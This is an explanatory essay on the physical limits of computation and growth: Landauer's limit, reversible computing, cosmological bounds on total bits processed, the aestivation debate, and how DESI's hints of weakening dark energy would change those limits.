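Rolf Landauer of IBM worked out in 1961 what it costs to erase information. Erasing a bit means setting it to 0 whatever it was before, so two possible states become one and the computer's entropy falls by *k* ln 2. The entropy of the surroundings must rise by at least that much. Adding entropy to surroundings at temperature *T* takes heat equal to *T* times the entropy, so each erased bit releases at least

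*kT* ln 2

of heat, which is Landauer's limit. At 20 °C it comes to 2.8 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

IEEE Spectrum's *Zeptojoule nanomagnetic switch supports fundamental limit of computing* reports that Eric Lutz and colleagues used a laser trap in 2012 to show that the energy needed to erase a bit can get down to the Landauer limit. Another team tested the limit on tiny magnets, which are more like real computer memory, according to Physics Today's *Nanoscale magnet tests the Landauer limit* (2016). Chips from 2016 to 2018 were still about a million times above the limit, according to notes from the University of Cambridge, so engineers had plenty of room to improve them.

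Heat would stop Lloyd's one-kilogram, one-litre computer well before it reached its top speed, because a computer has to erase its errors and erasing them releases heat. Lloyd calculates that the computer could radiate this heat away at top speed only if fewer than one operation in ten billion went wrong. Even then it would need 4 × 10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the Sun gives out.

### Computing without erasing

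Landauer's limit applies only to erasure, so a computer that erases nothing can avoid it. A program that adds 3 and 5 and keeps only the 8 has lost information, because 8 could also have come from 2 and 6. If it keeps the 3 along with the 8, it can recover the 5 by subtraction, so in principle the addition need not release any heat.

In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that every computation can be done reversibly. The computer keeps all its intermediate results until it has the answer, copies the answer, and then runs the program backwards, which turns the intermediate results back into blank memory. The method takes more steps and more memory, but the only memory it uses up is the space for the answer. Some common tasks, such as encryption and lossless compression, are already reversible as a whole, because the user must be able to recover the original.

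Reversible computing does not make computation free. New memory needs clearing before its first use, and correcting an error erases a bit. There is also a kind of friction. Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, point out that in the most realistic designs, driving the computation forward creates entropy in inverse proportion to the time each step takes. Going half as fast halves this waste, but it also gives random errors twice as long to creep in. If a step takes time *t*, its total cost is

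*a*/*t* + *bt*

where *a* measures the friction and *b* the rate of errors. The cost is lowest when *t* is √(*a*/*b*), and it is then 2√(*ab*). Better engineering can reduce *a* and *b*, and so the cost of each step, far below Landauer's figure. As long as neither reaches zero, a civilisation with a finite supply of energy can perform only a finite number of steps.

### A computer as large as the solar system

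*Rebuilding the Habitable Zone From the Bottom Up with Computational Zones* (Scharf and Witkowski, 2023) considers computers that surround a star and run on its light. The Sun gives out 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. A shell the size of Neptune's orbit that captured all of it would settle at about 72 degrees above absolute zero, where it would radiate as much energy as it absorbed. At that temperature, the Sun's whole output is enough to erase about 5 × 10⁴⁷ bits a second. Under Lloyd's formula, a single kilogram of matter could perform a thousand times as many operations a second. A civilisation whose computers erased bits as freely as today's do would therefore run short of energy long before it reached the limit on speed.

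Light takes 8.3 hours to cross Neptune's orbit. That would feel like more than nine years to minds that think 10,000 times as fast as people, a speed Yudkowsky and Soares suggest is possible. Signal delays are also a problem on a small scale, because each bit in Lloyd's litre could flip about ten billion times while a signal crossed from one side to the other.

The designer has to choose between a lower temperature and shorter delays. A shell four times as wide would have half the absolute temperature, so the same sunlight could power twice as many erasures, but messages would take four times as long. A very large computer therefore suits jobs whose parts need little communication, and it might resemble a scientific community more than a single mind.

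### How much energy can anyone collect?

A civilisation could spread to other stars and galaxies, but the expansion of the universe limits the resources it could ever gather. In *Universal Limits on Computation* (2004), the physicists Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman estimate the total as follows.

1. The expansion carries distant galaxies away from us, and the further away they are, the faster they recede. Beyond about 14 billion light-years they recede faster than light. If the expansion keeps accelerating as it does now, nothing that leaves them from now on will ever arrive here.
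2. Suppose that machines set out today at almost the speed of light, turn all the matter they meet into radiation and beam it home. The beam has to make the return journey, so it arrives only if it starts from within half that distance. This leaves an eighth of the volume.
3. The expansion weakens the radiation on its way, and on average only an eighth of the energy gets home. The civilisation collects a sixty-fourth of what was there, or about 3.5 × 10⁶⁷ joules.
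4. In an accelerating universe, space itself has a faint glow with a temperature of about 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ degrees above absolute zero. Nobody can keep a computer colder than that without spending energy. At this temperature, erasing one bit costs 2.6 × 10⁻⁵³ joules.
5. Dividing the energy by the cost gives 1.35 × 10¹²⁰ bits.

The machines could also do the computing on site and send home only the results. The weakening of the radiation would then matter much less, but each machine would lose contact with home after a limited time. Krauss and Starkman estimate that this plan would process about a sixth as many bits.

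Krauss and Starkman's assumptions are generous in most respects. The machines travel at nearly the speed of light, never fail, and turn even dark matter, whose nature is unknown, into usable energy. But the limit counts each bit as using the full energy of an erasure, and a reversible computer could perform many steps for each bit it erased. The argument also assumes that the expansion of the universe will keep accelerating for ever. In 2024 and 2025 the DESI survey of galaxies reported hints that dark energy, which causes the acceleration, may be weakening. This limit would no longer apply if the acceleration stopped, though Krauss and Starkman find that it would be much tighter if the acceleration grew stronger.

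### Would it pay to wait?

The low temperature in step 4 suggests that a civilisation could compute more by waiting. The minimum energy needed to erase a bit, Landauer's limit, is proportional to temperature, so a joule can erase more bits in a colder universe. The radiation that fills space is now 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, and in roughly a trillion years the universe will reach its final temperature, about 10³⁰ times lower. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) argue in *That is not dead which can eternal lie* that a civilisation that wants to compute as much as possible should gather resources, stay dormant while the universe is warm, and use the resources once it has cooled. By their figures, the mass of the Earth could then power more computing than the whole observable universe could today.

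They offer this as a possible reason nobody has seen aliens. The aliens may be aestivating, as some animals do when they sleep through a hot summer.

The full factor of 10³⁰ is out of reach in practice. By the paper's own figures, a civilisation the size of a supercluster of galaxies would need about 10¹⁷ years at the final temperature to radiate away the heat from erasing one bit. Sandberg and colleagues consider it more realistic to run at a hundred-millionth of a degree above absolute zero, in which case waiting would gain a factor of about 300 million. At that temperature, the energy in Krauss and Starkman's calculation would be enough for about 4 × 10⁹⁸ erasures instead of 10¹²⁰.

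Bennett and colleagues argue that there is no reason to wait at all yet. Sandberg had confirmed that they summarised the argument fairly, but they think it contains a hidden assumption, that a computer must send its entropy into the radiation of empty space. It can use anything that is not yet in equilibrium. Take two equal blocks of metal, at 400 and 100 degrees above absolute zero. An engine that runs on the heat flowing between them can erase bits and put the entropy into the cooler block, until both are at 250 degrees. The total entropy of the blocks has then risen by

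*C* ln(250² / (400 × 100)) = 0.45*C*

where *C* is the heat that warms one block by one degree. Dividing this by *k* ln 2 gives the number of bits erased. The temperature of the sky does not come into the calculation, so the owner gains nothing by waiting for it to fall.

Waiting pays only when a civilisation controls all the matter it can reach and has brought all of it to the same temperature. If that matter is at temperature *T*ᵣ and the sky is at *T*, the number of bits it can erase is proportional to

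*T*ᵣ/*T* − 1 − ln(*T*ᵣ/*T*)

A sky at one hundredth of the matter's temperature then allows 14 times as many erasures as a sky at one tenth. Even at that stage, the civilisation could use spare matter to enclose some of the radiation in space, let the sky outside cool, and exploit the temperature difference. Bennett and colleagues conclude that a cooling universe is a reason for a civilisation to take control of more of it rather than lie dormant.

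The reply seems right for the universe as it is now, with its hot stars and cold planets. It also makes aestivation a poor explanation for the absence of visible aliens, since they would have good reason to be active now. It is less clear whether the reply holds for the distant future, because Bennett and colleagues used a simple model that leaves out the expansion of space.

### How soon would growth meet the bounds?

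Numbers like 10⁵⁰ and 10¹²⁰ look too large to matter, but steady growth reaches them surprisingly soon. As with errors in a chaotic system, the time left is

doubling time × log₂(limit / present level)

This table applies the formula to the best-known cases.

| What grows | From | To | Doubling time | Doublings | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations per second from one kilogram | 10¹⁰ | 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ | 2 years | 135 | 271 |
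| All the bits that a civilisation has ever processed | 1 | 1.35 × 10¹²⁰ | 18 months | 399 | 599 |
| Energy use, up to all the sunlight reaching the Earth | 18 terawatts | 173,000 terawatts | 30 years | 13 | 398 |
| Energy use, up to the Sun's whole output | 18 terawatts | 3.8 × 10¹⁴ terawatts | 30 years | 44 | 1,333 |
| Energy use, up to the output of 100 billion such stars | 18 terawatts | 3.8 × 10²⁵ terawatts | 30 years | 81 | 2,433 |
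| The economy, up to one person's present living standard per atom in the galaxy | 10¹⁰ people | 10⁷⁰ people | 15 years | 199 | 2,990 |

Lloyd wrote that Moore's law would take 250 years to reach his limit, if it lasted that long, which he thought highly unlikely. He assumed a computer that performed 10¹⁰ operations a second in 2000 and a doubling every two years. Those assumptions give 271 years, and a doubling every 18 months gives 203. Memory would reach its limit sooner, because going from 10¹⁰ bits to 2 × 10³¹ takes 71 doublings, or 142 years at two years each.

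Krauss and Starkman give 600 years as the longest Moore's law could last for any civilisation, but don't show how they got that figure. One way to reach it is to start from a single bit and double the total every 18 months, which gives 399 doublings in just under 600 years. Beenakker estimated in 2007 that all the computers ever built had performed about 10³⁰ operations, which accounts for 100 of those doublings. The other 299 would take 449 years at 18 months each, or 599 at two years. Vinding (2017), in *The future of growth*, reports that Krauss later gave less than 400 years for our own civilisation, and thinks the difference is partly because we have already completed some of the doublings.

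These dates hardly depend on the exact bounds. Replacing 10¹²⁰ with the more realistic 4 × 10⁹⁸ makes the limit more than 10²¹ times smaller, but a civilisation would reach it only 107 years sooner. The dates depend far more on the assumption that growth stays steady.

The physicist Tom Murphy (2022), in *Limits to economic growth*, does the same calculation for energy. He assumes growth of 2.3 per cent a year, roughly the historical rate, because it multiplies energy use by ten every century. People would then need all the sunlight that reaches the Earth in about 400 years. Switching to nuclear fusion would not help for long, because almost all the energy that people use ends up as heat. Murphy balances the heat the Earth receives against the heat it radiates:

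*F*(1 − *α*) + *p* = 4*σT*⁴

Here *F* is the strength of sunlight (1,360 watts per square metre), *α* is the share of it that the Earth reflects (29 per cent), *σ* is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant and *p* is the waste heat, spread over the same area as the sunlight. He then adds 33 degrees for greenhouse gases. At present *p* is about 0.14 watts per square metre. The surface reaches the boiling point of water when *p* is about 2,070, or 15,000 times as much. That would happen in 417 years.

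Murphy does not expect this to happen. Growth in energy use has already slowed, and he uses the calculation to show that it must stop. In *Murphy's law or follies of a finite*, Noah Smith criticises Murphy's conclusions about the economy but accepts his point about energy and waste heat.

Moving into space postpones the limit, but by less than the table suggests. The galaxy is about 100,000 light-years across, so nobody could collect the output of all its stars within 2,433 years. In *t* years, a civilisation can spread through a sphere with a radius of at most *t* light-years, and the volume of that sphere grows by a fraction 3/*t* a year. That rate is 3 per cent after 100 years, falls below 2.3 per cent after 130 years, and is 0.03 per cent after 10,000 years. In the long run, no civilisation can add matter and energy fast enough to keep growing at a fixed percentage rate, however intelligent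 its members are.

### Can the economy grow without more matter?

Wealth might keep growing after energy use stops growing, since people could pay for things that need little energy. Murphy doubts this could last long. Suppose half of the economy depends on physical resources when their supply stops growing. If the economy still grows tenfold each century, the share that depends on those resources falls to 5 per cent after 100 years and 0.5 per cent after 200. He argues that food and energy would then cost almost nothing, so one person could buy the whole supply and raise the price.

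This argument is not convincing by itself. Farming was once most of the economy and is now about 1 per cent of it in the United States, but nobody has bought up all the food. Murphy's argument that efficiency has limits is stronger. The best lamps are within a factor of three of the theoretical maximum, so if they kept improving tenfold each century, they would reach it in less than 50 years.

Hanson's 2009 blog post *Limits To Growth* assumes an economy that doubles every 15 years, or grows by 4.7 per cent a year. After 10,000 years, it would have doubled 667 times and grown by a factor of about 10²⁰⁰. The galaxy has roughly 10⁷⁰ atoms. With ten billion people today, each atom would have to support the equivalent of 10¹⁴⁰ people at the present standard of living. Slower growth leads to the same difficulty. Holden Karnofsky's *This can't go on* assumes growth of only 2 per cent a year. After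 8,200 years, the economy would be 3 × 10⁷⁰ times its present size, a multiple larger than the number of atoms in the galaxy.

Hanson wrote the post during an exchange with the economist Bryan Caplan, who objected that economics is about value, not matter. In Econlib's *Robin's atoms* (2009), Caplan imagines a universe with one person and a perfect virtual-reality machine, in which anything the person thinks of happens. He asks why this person's standard of living is not infinitely higher than ours.

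Hanson answers by asking what people would risk for such a life. Suppose that someone on the edge of survival values income by its square root, so that four times the income is worth twice as much. A life 10¹⁴⁰ times as rich is then worth 10⁷⁰ times as much. If offered a guaranteed twentyfold rise in income, which would bring them up to today's average, this person should turn it down for a chance at the richer life. They should do so even if they would win only when 69 ten-sided dice all came up 1. Hardly anyone would accept that gamble, and Hanson concludes that no experience could be worth so much to a human being. That seems right for humans as they are. He allows that someone might design creatures with different values, and the limit would then depend on what those creatures wanted.

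Another reply, *Staving off cosmic Malthus* (2009), questions whether atoms are the right thing to count, since there may be more "room at the bottom". Lloyd's kilogram does store about a million bits for every atom it started with. But a millionfold increase is only 20 doublings, which would take 300 years at Hanson's rate. Even if the limit were 10¹²⁰ instead of 10⁷⁰, growth at that rate would use up the extra room in 2,500 years.

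Vinding adds that Hanson expects growth to speed up, perhaps until the economy doubles every week or two. If it doubled every 15 days, the 667 doublings needed to reach Hanson's factor of 10²⁰⁰ would take 27 years. In that time nobody could travel further than 27 light-years, and only a few hundred stars are that close. In less than seven years, the economy would be so large that each of the solar system's roughly 10⁵⁷ atoms would have to support one person at today's standard of living.

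## Does the fall of earlier limits suggest that the ultimate ones will fall?

All these dates assume that present physics is at least roughly right. When Vinding argued from similar figures that growth must eventually slow almost to nothing, the researcher Caspar Oesterheld raised an objection. People had made apparently solid predictions about the limits to growth before, and quite a few of them had turned out wrong. The objection is an inductive argument, which reasons from past cases to new ones:

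1. People have confidently declared many limits permanent, and a good number of those limits fell.
2. Physicists now hold the ultimate limits with confidence.
3. So the ultimate limits may fall too.

Vinding accepts the conclusion in this weak form but thinks such a failure is unlikely. The physical limits depend on well-established laws and measurements being roughly valid, which is a much safer assumption than the ones behind the failed predictions, such as those about the supply of food and natural resources.

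Vinding then points out a weakness in this reply. The earlier predictions failed mostly because people found ways round real limits. A law can therefore be correct without preventing progress, as Abbe's formula for microscopes shows.

Vinding adds that the uncertainty "cuts both ways", since the true ceilings could also be far lower than the estimates. One example is Don Page's argument in *Is Our Universe Likely to Decay within 20 Billion Years?* If the universe lasted long enough, random fluctuations of empty space would produce far more observers than evolution ever did, and almost none of them would see an orderly world. We do see one, so Page infers that the universe will probably decay within 19 billion years. If this speculative argument is right, calculations that assume an endless future give limits that are far too high. Past errors by experts are a reason to trust the present figures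 less, but they don't show whether those figures are too high or too low.

### Do the ultimate limits belong with the fallen ones?

Most of the claims that fell were about the methods known at the time, while the rule that no signal travels faster than light applies to any method. People could see this difference before they knew which claims would survive, so it is not just hindsight.

The inventions that showed pessimists had underestimated engineers still obeyed the laws of physics. The Wrights' aircraft followed Newton's laws of motion, and a nuclear reactor conserves energy, so these successes are also evidence for those laws.

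However, some supposed laws of nature have also turned out to be false. Nineteenth-century chemists believed that no element could turn into another, and that the total mass never changes in a reaction. Radioactivity refuted the first belief and relativity the second. Until 1956 most physicists assumed that the laws of physics are the same for any process and its mirror image. Tsung-Dao Lee and Chen-Ning Yang then noticed that nobody had tested this for the force behind some kinds of radioactive decay, and within months Chien-Shiung Wu and colleagues showed that it was false for that force.

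In *The problem of what exists*, Davies describes the whole history of physics as one in which rules that seemed fundamental repeatedly turned out to depend on local circumstances, and borrows Martin Rees's word for such rules, "by-laws". For example, some of the twenty or so constants in the standard theory of particles may have settled at their values by accident as the early universe cooled. This history supports the inductive argument better than Newcomb's mistake does, because it concerns laws rather than machines. But a by-law still limits everyone who lives where it applies, and nobody knows how to change one.

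When well-tested laws have failed, they have also remained almost exactly true wherever people had tested them, and failed under conditions no one had yet examined. Burning petrol does reduce the total mass, but by less than one part in a billion, too little for any chemist's balance to have detected. Newton's formula for the energy of a moving car is wrong by less than one part in a hundred trillion at motorway speed. A future theory might therefore allow surprising things near a black hole, but it is very unlikely to allow a perpetual motion machine under everyday conditions.

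The inductive argument is stronger against estimates such as 10¹²⁰ bits, because they combine laws with further assumptions. Jordan, for example, got round Lloyd's figure for speed without changing quantum mechanics. The estimate of 10¹²⁰ also depends on dark energy, which physicists discovered only in 1998 and cannot explain. According to *Dark energy could be fading* (Schilling, 2026), ordinary matter makes up just 4.9 per cent of the universe, and the rest is dark energy and dark matter. Vinding's confidence seems justified for the speed of light and the conservation of energy, but less so for forecasts about the whole universe.

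Mathematical limits are even less likely to fall. A discovery in physics could not refute Turing's proof about the halting problem, though it could in principle reveal a machine that the proof does not cover.

### Does new physics remove limits or add them?

Newton's theory set no maximum speed. Relativity introduced one, but also showed that a gram of matter contains about two billion times as much energy as burning a gram of petrol releases. Quantum mechanics limited the precision of measurements and led to the transistor and the laser. Major discoveries have usually both set new limits and opened new possibilities, so there is little reason to expect that new physics will only remove limits.

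The discovery of dark energy added a limit to computation, which physicists had thought could continue for ever. In 1979 Freeman Dyson asked whether living things could have infinitely many thoughts with a finite supply of energy. In *The Ultimate Fate of Life in an Accelerating Universe*, Freese and Kinney explain Dyson's reasoning, which treats thinking as computation.

1. A creature at temperature *T* can think at a rate proportional to *T*, and uses energy at a rate proportional to *T*². By cooling down it thinks more slowly, but each thought costs less.
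2. A very cold creature cannot get rid of its heat fast enough, because the most it can radiate is proportional to *T*³. It therefore has to hibernate, and to stay awake for a share of the time proportional to *T*.
3. Its average rate of thinking is then proportional to *T*², and its average use of energy to *T*³.
4. Let *T* fall in proportion to 1/*t*^0.4, where *t* is time. From *t* = 1 onwards, in suitable units, the total amount of thinking is 5(*t*^0.2 − 1) and the total energy used is 5(1 − 1/*t*^0.2).

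By *t* = 10¹⁰, the creature has had 495 units of thought and used 4.95 units of energy. By *t* = 10¹⁵, it has had 4,995 units of thought and used 4.995 units of energy. Its total thought grows without limit while its total energy use stays below 5 units.

The plan works only if the surroundings keep getting colder. They would if the expansion of the universe were slowing down, as Dyson assumed. But if dark energy is constant, space eventually stops cooling. Soon after astronomers discovered that the expansion is speeding up, Krauss and Starkman concluded in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* that life cannot be eternal. The discovery made the plan fail even though the creatures were as clever as before.

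Davies argued that if dark energy is constant, the universe can never contain more than about 10¹²² bits of information. A full description of 400 entangled quantum bits takes 2⁴⁰⁰ numbers, or about 2.6 × 10¹²⁰, which is close to the capacity of the universe today. Davies therefore predicted that a quantum computer with more than about 400 entangled parts would not work as designed. He assumed that the universe must be able to store every number in the description, which standard quantum mechanics does not require. Engineers can test the prediction by building such a computer. If it works, another proposed limit will have fallen, though most physicists did not accept this one.

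### Is dark energy weakening?

The limits on future computing would change again if dark energy turned out not to be constant. The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) maps the positions of almost 50 million galaxies to measure how the universe has expanded. In March 2025, the project announced stronger hints that dark energy changes over time (Berkeley Lab, 2025). If the hints are right, the expansion is still speeding up, but less and less strongly.

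Cosmologists describe dark energy by a number *w*, its pressure divided by its energy density. Constant dark energy has *w* = −1, and a substance with *w* above −1/3 does not speed up the expansion at all. The usual test fits the data with the formula

*w* = *w*₀ + *w*ₐ(1 − *a*)

where *a* is the size of the universe compared with today. If dark energy is constant, *w*₀ is −1 and *w*ₐ is 0. Abbott, Adamow and colleagues (2026), in *Constraints on Dynamical Dark Energy from Multiple Probes*, combined DESI's map with exploding stars, the distortion of galaxy images by gravity, and radiation left over from the early universe. They found −0.82 for *w*₀ and −0.63 for *w*ₐ.

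Abbott and colleagues' result is 3.0 standard deviations from constant dark energy. If dark energy were constant, chance would produce a gap that large about once in 370 tries. Physicists usually wait for five standard deviations, or less than one chance in a million, before they claim a discovery. When they left out one type of evidence at a time, Abbott and colleagues found gaps ranging from 2.3 to 3.2 standard deviations.

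The case looked stronger in 2025. Schilling quotes the cosmologist George Efstathiou, who says the DESI team put the chance of a fluke at 1 in 50,000. Efstathiou is even more confident that the team's interpretation is wrong, while Catherine Heymans, the Astronomer Royal for Scotland, is "very convinced" by the result. Wang, Wang and Zhang (2026) report in *Study of dynamical dark energy using DESI DR2 BAO* that the gap shrank to 3.2 standard deviations after astronomers recalibrated one of the main sets of exploding stars. With other sets of stars and other formulas for *w*, the gap ranged from 2.1 to 3.7.

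The strength of the evidence also depends on the statistical method. Tucker (2026), in *Supernovae Unite*, analysed 2,884 exploding stars together with the other data and found a preference for changing dark energy of 2.5 standard deviations by one method and 3.1 by another. A third method, which penalises a theory for having extra adjustable numbers, gave only a weak preference. *Cosmological constraints from the DESI DR1 Bispectrum Full-Shape and DR2 BAO* (2026) reports no significant preference in DESI's data alone. The evidence appears only when cosmologists combine different kinds of measurement, so an unnoticed error in one of them could produce it. Berkeley Lab (2026) expects the first dark energy results from the full five-year survey in 2027.

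### What would weaker dark energy change?

Suppose that dark energy fades until matter controls the expansion again. *Relaxation Dark Energy* (2026) describes a model in which this happens, and finds that the universe would then have no event horizon, the boundary beyond which signals sent from here never arrive. The calculation is short. A light signal that leaves at time *t*₀ can eventually reach any galaxy whose present distance is less than

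*c* ∫ d*t* / *a*(*t*), from *t*₀ onwards

With constant dark energy, *a* eventually grows exponentially and the integral has a finite value, about 14 billion light-years if the growth is already exponential. If matter dominates instead, *a* grows as *t*^(2/3) and the integral grows as *t*^(1/3), which has no upper limit, so the signal eventually reaches every galaxy. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) uses the term "affectable universe" for the part of the universe that people can still influence, which in this case would be the whole universe.

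Both assumptions behind the limit of 10¹²⁰ bits would then fail, because the supply of matter would have no fixed limit and space would keep getting colder. Dyson's plan might then work. Freese and Kinney show that it might work even if the expansion speeds up for ever, as long as *w* stays at a fixed value above −1. But a civilisation in such a universe could collect only a finite amount of matter, so it could store only a finite number of memories. Like any computer with limited memory, it would eventually have to repeat itself. Krauss and Starkman also dispute Dyson's reasoning, arguing that a finite system must eventually reach its lowest energy and stop. Freese and Kinney reply that this lowest energy keeps falling as the horizon grows, but they admit that this is speculative.

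Fading dark energy could also lead to a collapse. *Principle of no paradoxical Universe* (2026) points out that if dark energy becomes negative, it will pull the universe back together. Gialamas (2026), in *Evolving dark energy after DESI*, fitted a simple model of this kind to the data and found that, if the model is right, the universe has a 93.8 per cent probability of eventually collapsing.

| Future of dark energy | Can a signal from here reach every galaxy? | Does space keep getting colder? | Total computing |
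|---|---|---|---|
| Stays constant | No | No, it levels off | At most about 10¹²⁰ bits |
| Thins out slowly, with *w* fixed between −1 and −1/3 | No | Yes | Perhaps endless, with limited memory |
| Fades until matter takes over | Yes | Yes | Perhaps endless |
| Becomes negative | Only if the signal arrives before the collapse | No, it heats up in the end | Probably finite, because time runs out |
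| Grows stronger (*w* below −1) | No | No, it gets warmer | Much less than 10¹²⁰ bits |

Cosmologists cannot yet tell from the data which of these futures will happen. If the formula that Abbott and colleagues fitted stayed true, the expansion would stop speeding up in roughly ten billion years, when the universe was about 1.7 times its present size. But cosmologists chose the formula because it describes the past conveniently, and no theory requires the universe to follow it in future.

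Even the most hopeful case would not allow steady exponential growth. A signal's reach would grow as *t*^(1/3), so the volume within reach, and the matter in it, would grow only in proportion to *t*. Each doubling of the matter within reach would take about twice as long as the one before.

### Faster than light, and into other universes

Vinding mentions Ray Kurzweil's speculation that people might find ways to travel faster than light and so reach more matter and energy. Relativity makes this more than an engineering problem. Suppose a ship reaches a star four light-years away in one year. According to relativity, an observer moving in the same direction at more than a quarter of the speed of light would find that the ship arrived before it left. If the observer could also launch such ships, a message could get back to Earth before anyone had sent it. Faster-than-light travel would therefore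 mean that part of relativity is wrong or that effects can come before their causes.

Freese and Kinney suggest wormholes, which are tunnels between distant places. A traveller could use one to get around the speed limit without breaking it, because the traveller would never overtake a ray of light in the same tunnel. General relativity does not rule wormholes out, but a tunnel wide enough to use would collapse unless something with negative energy held it open. Physicists know how to produce negative energy only in tiny amounts, and wormholes lead to the same puzzle about cause and effect.

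Faster travel would also help growth less than one might expect. The observable universe has about 10⁸⁰ atoms, some ten billion times as many as our galaxy. Instant access to all of them would allow about 33 more doublings, which would take only 500 years at Hanson's doubling time of 15 years.

Another proposal is to make new universes. Some physicists have argued that known theories might allow a tiny region of space to inflate into a new universe, and Freese and Kinney imagine future beings who create one in a laboratory and move into it. *Life, the Universe, and almost Everything* (2009) also discusses creating universes as a way for life to outlast this one. Vinding replies that it is unclear whether anything from our world could enter a new universe or get anything out of it. In the best-studied models, the new universe would look like a small black hole from outside and soon lose all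 contact with its makers.

If people could use everything in a second universe as large as the observable one, their resources would double, which would allow 15 more years of growth at Hanson's rate. They would need two more universes for the next 15 years, and four for the 15 after that.

Vinding does not rule out any of these possibilities, or the even more speculative one that the laws of nature could be rewritten. Freese and Kinney call it "hubris" to think that anyone today can foresee every idea that future beings will have. That is fair, but our inability to foresee an idea is not evidence that it exists. Some of the proposals have much better support than others. Measurements give some evidence that dark energy is weakening, while the only support for wormholes and laboratory universes is that they are consistent with certain equations.

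### Can value grow without matter?

An economy might also escape the limits if value did not depend on the amount of matter. Vinding considers an argument that starts from the game of Go, whose board has 361 points, each of which can be empty, black or white. Go has about 2 × 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. If value came from the possible arrangements of matter, a few atoms might support an enormous economy.

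Vinding first answers that people pay for the actual state of things. A listener buys a particular song, and the other songs the same memory chip could have held add nothing to its value. The number of ways to arrange the galaxy's atoms is also the same today as it will be in ten thousand years, so it cannot make an economy grow.

Some arithmetic supports this answer. A memory of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible states, so if wealth were the number of possible states, adding one bit would double it. The economy could then keep up Hanson's rate of growth by adding one bit every 15 years, which is absurd. It would also be impossible to enjoy all the positions on a Go board one after another, because a civilisation that could process only 10¹²⁰ bits would get through fewer than one position in 10⁵⁰.

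In a better version of the argument, people could keep finding better arrangements of the same matter. A great novel uses no more ink than a bad one of the same length, so matter can become more valuable as people learn how to use it. Vinding's first answer does not address this version, because the better arrangement is an actual state. But a finite amount of matter in a finite space has a finite number of distinguishable states, and one of them must be at least as good as all the others. Once people had reached that state, they could not improve on it without more matter. There is therefore a limit, though nobody knows how much better than the present the best state would be. Hanson's gamble, in which hardly anyone would accept tiny odds of a vastly richer life, is a reason to doubt that the best state would be 10¹⁴⁰ times better for human beings.

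Value might also come from a long series of states, such as a life or a conversation, and then time matters too. Vinding's second answer applies here. Every economy depends on moving things or information, which takes energy. When the energy supply stops growing, the number of songs, conversations and discoveries per year must eventually stop growing too. People could still keep producing new ones for a very long time.

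### Do the limits matter soon?

A limit can be real and still make no difference for thousands of years. The fate of dark energy is the clearest example, because nobody can travel more than 600 light-years in 600 years, and the expansion of the universe has no noticeable effect on that scale. Even without the 10¹²⁰ limit, the speed of light would force steady growth to end within about the same time.

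Technologies vary greatly in how close they are to their ultimate limits, and for some the limits already matter. Computer chips can still improve a great deal before they reach Landauer's limit, but large electric motors already turn about 95 per cent of their electricity into motion, and a perfect motor would deliver only about 5 per cent more. Vinding argues in *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion* that many present technologies cannot become even ten times as efficient.

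Vinding notes that the world economy grew by around 6 per cent a year in the mid-1960s but by only about 3 per cent half a century later, after doubling in size three times. He therefore thinks that the fastest growth may already be over. Yet people use only about a ten-thousandth as much energy as reaches the Earth in sunlight. A shortage of energy in the universe therefore cannot explain the slowdown, and escaping the laws of physics would not have prevented it.

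How soon the limits matter also depends on what people want. Anders Sandberg, who studies how much a civilisation could achieve, told 80,000 Hours that the future is hard to predict partly because nobody knows what goals future people will have. A civilisation that wants as much computing as possible will eventually run into the physical limits, however high they are. Curing Alzheimer's disease, by contrast, would need no more energy or matter than the drug industry already uses.
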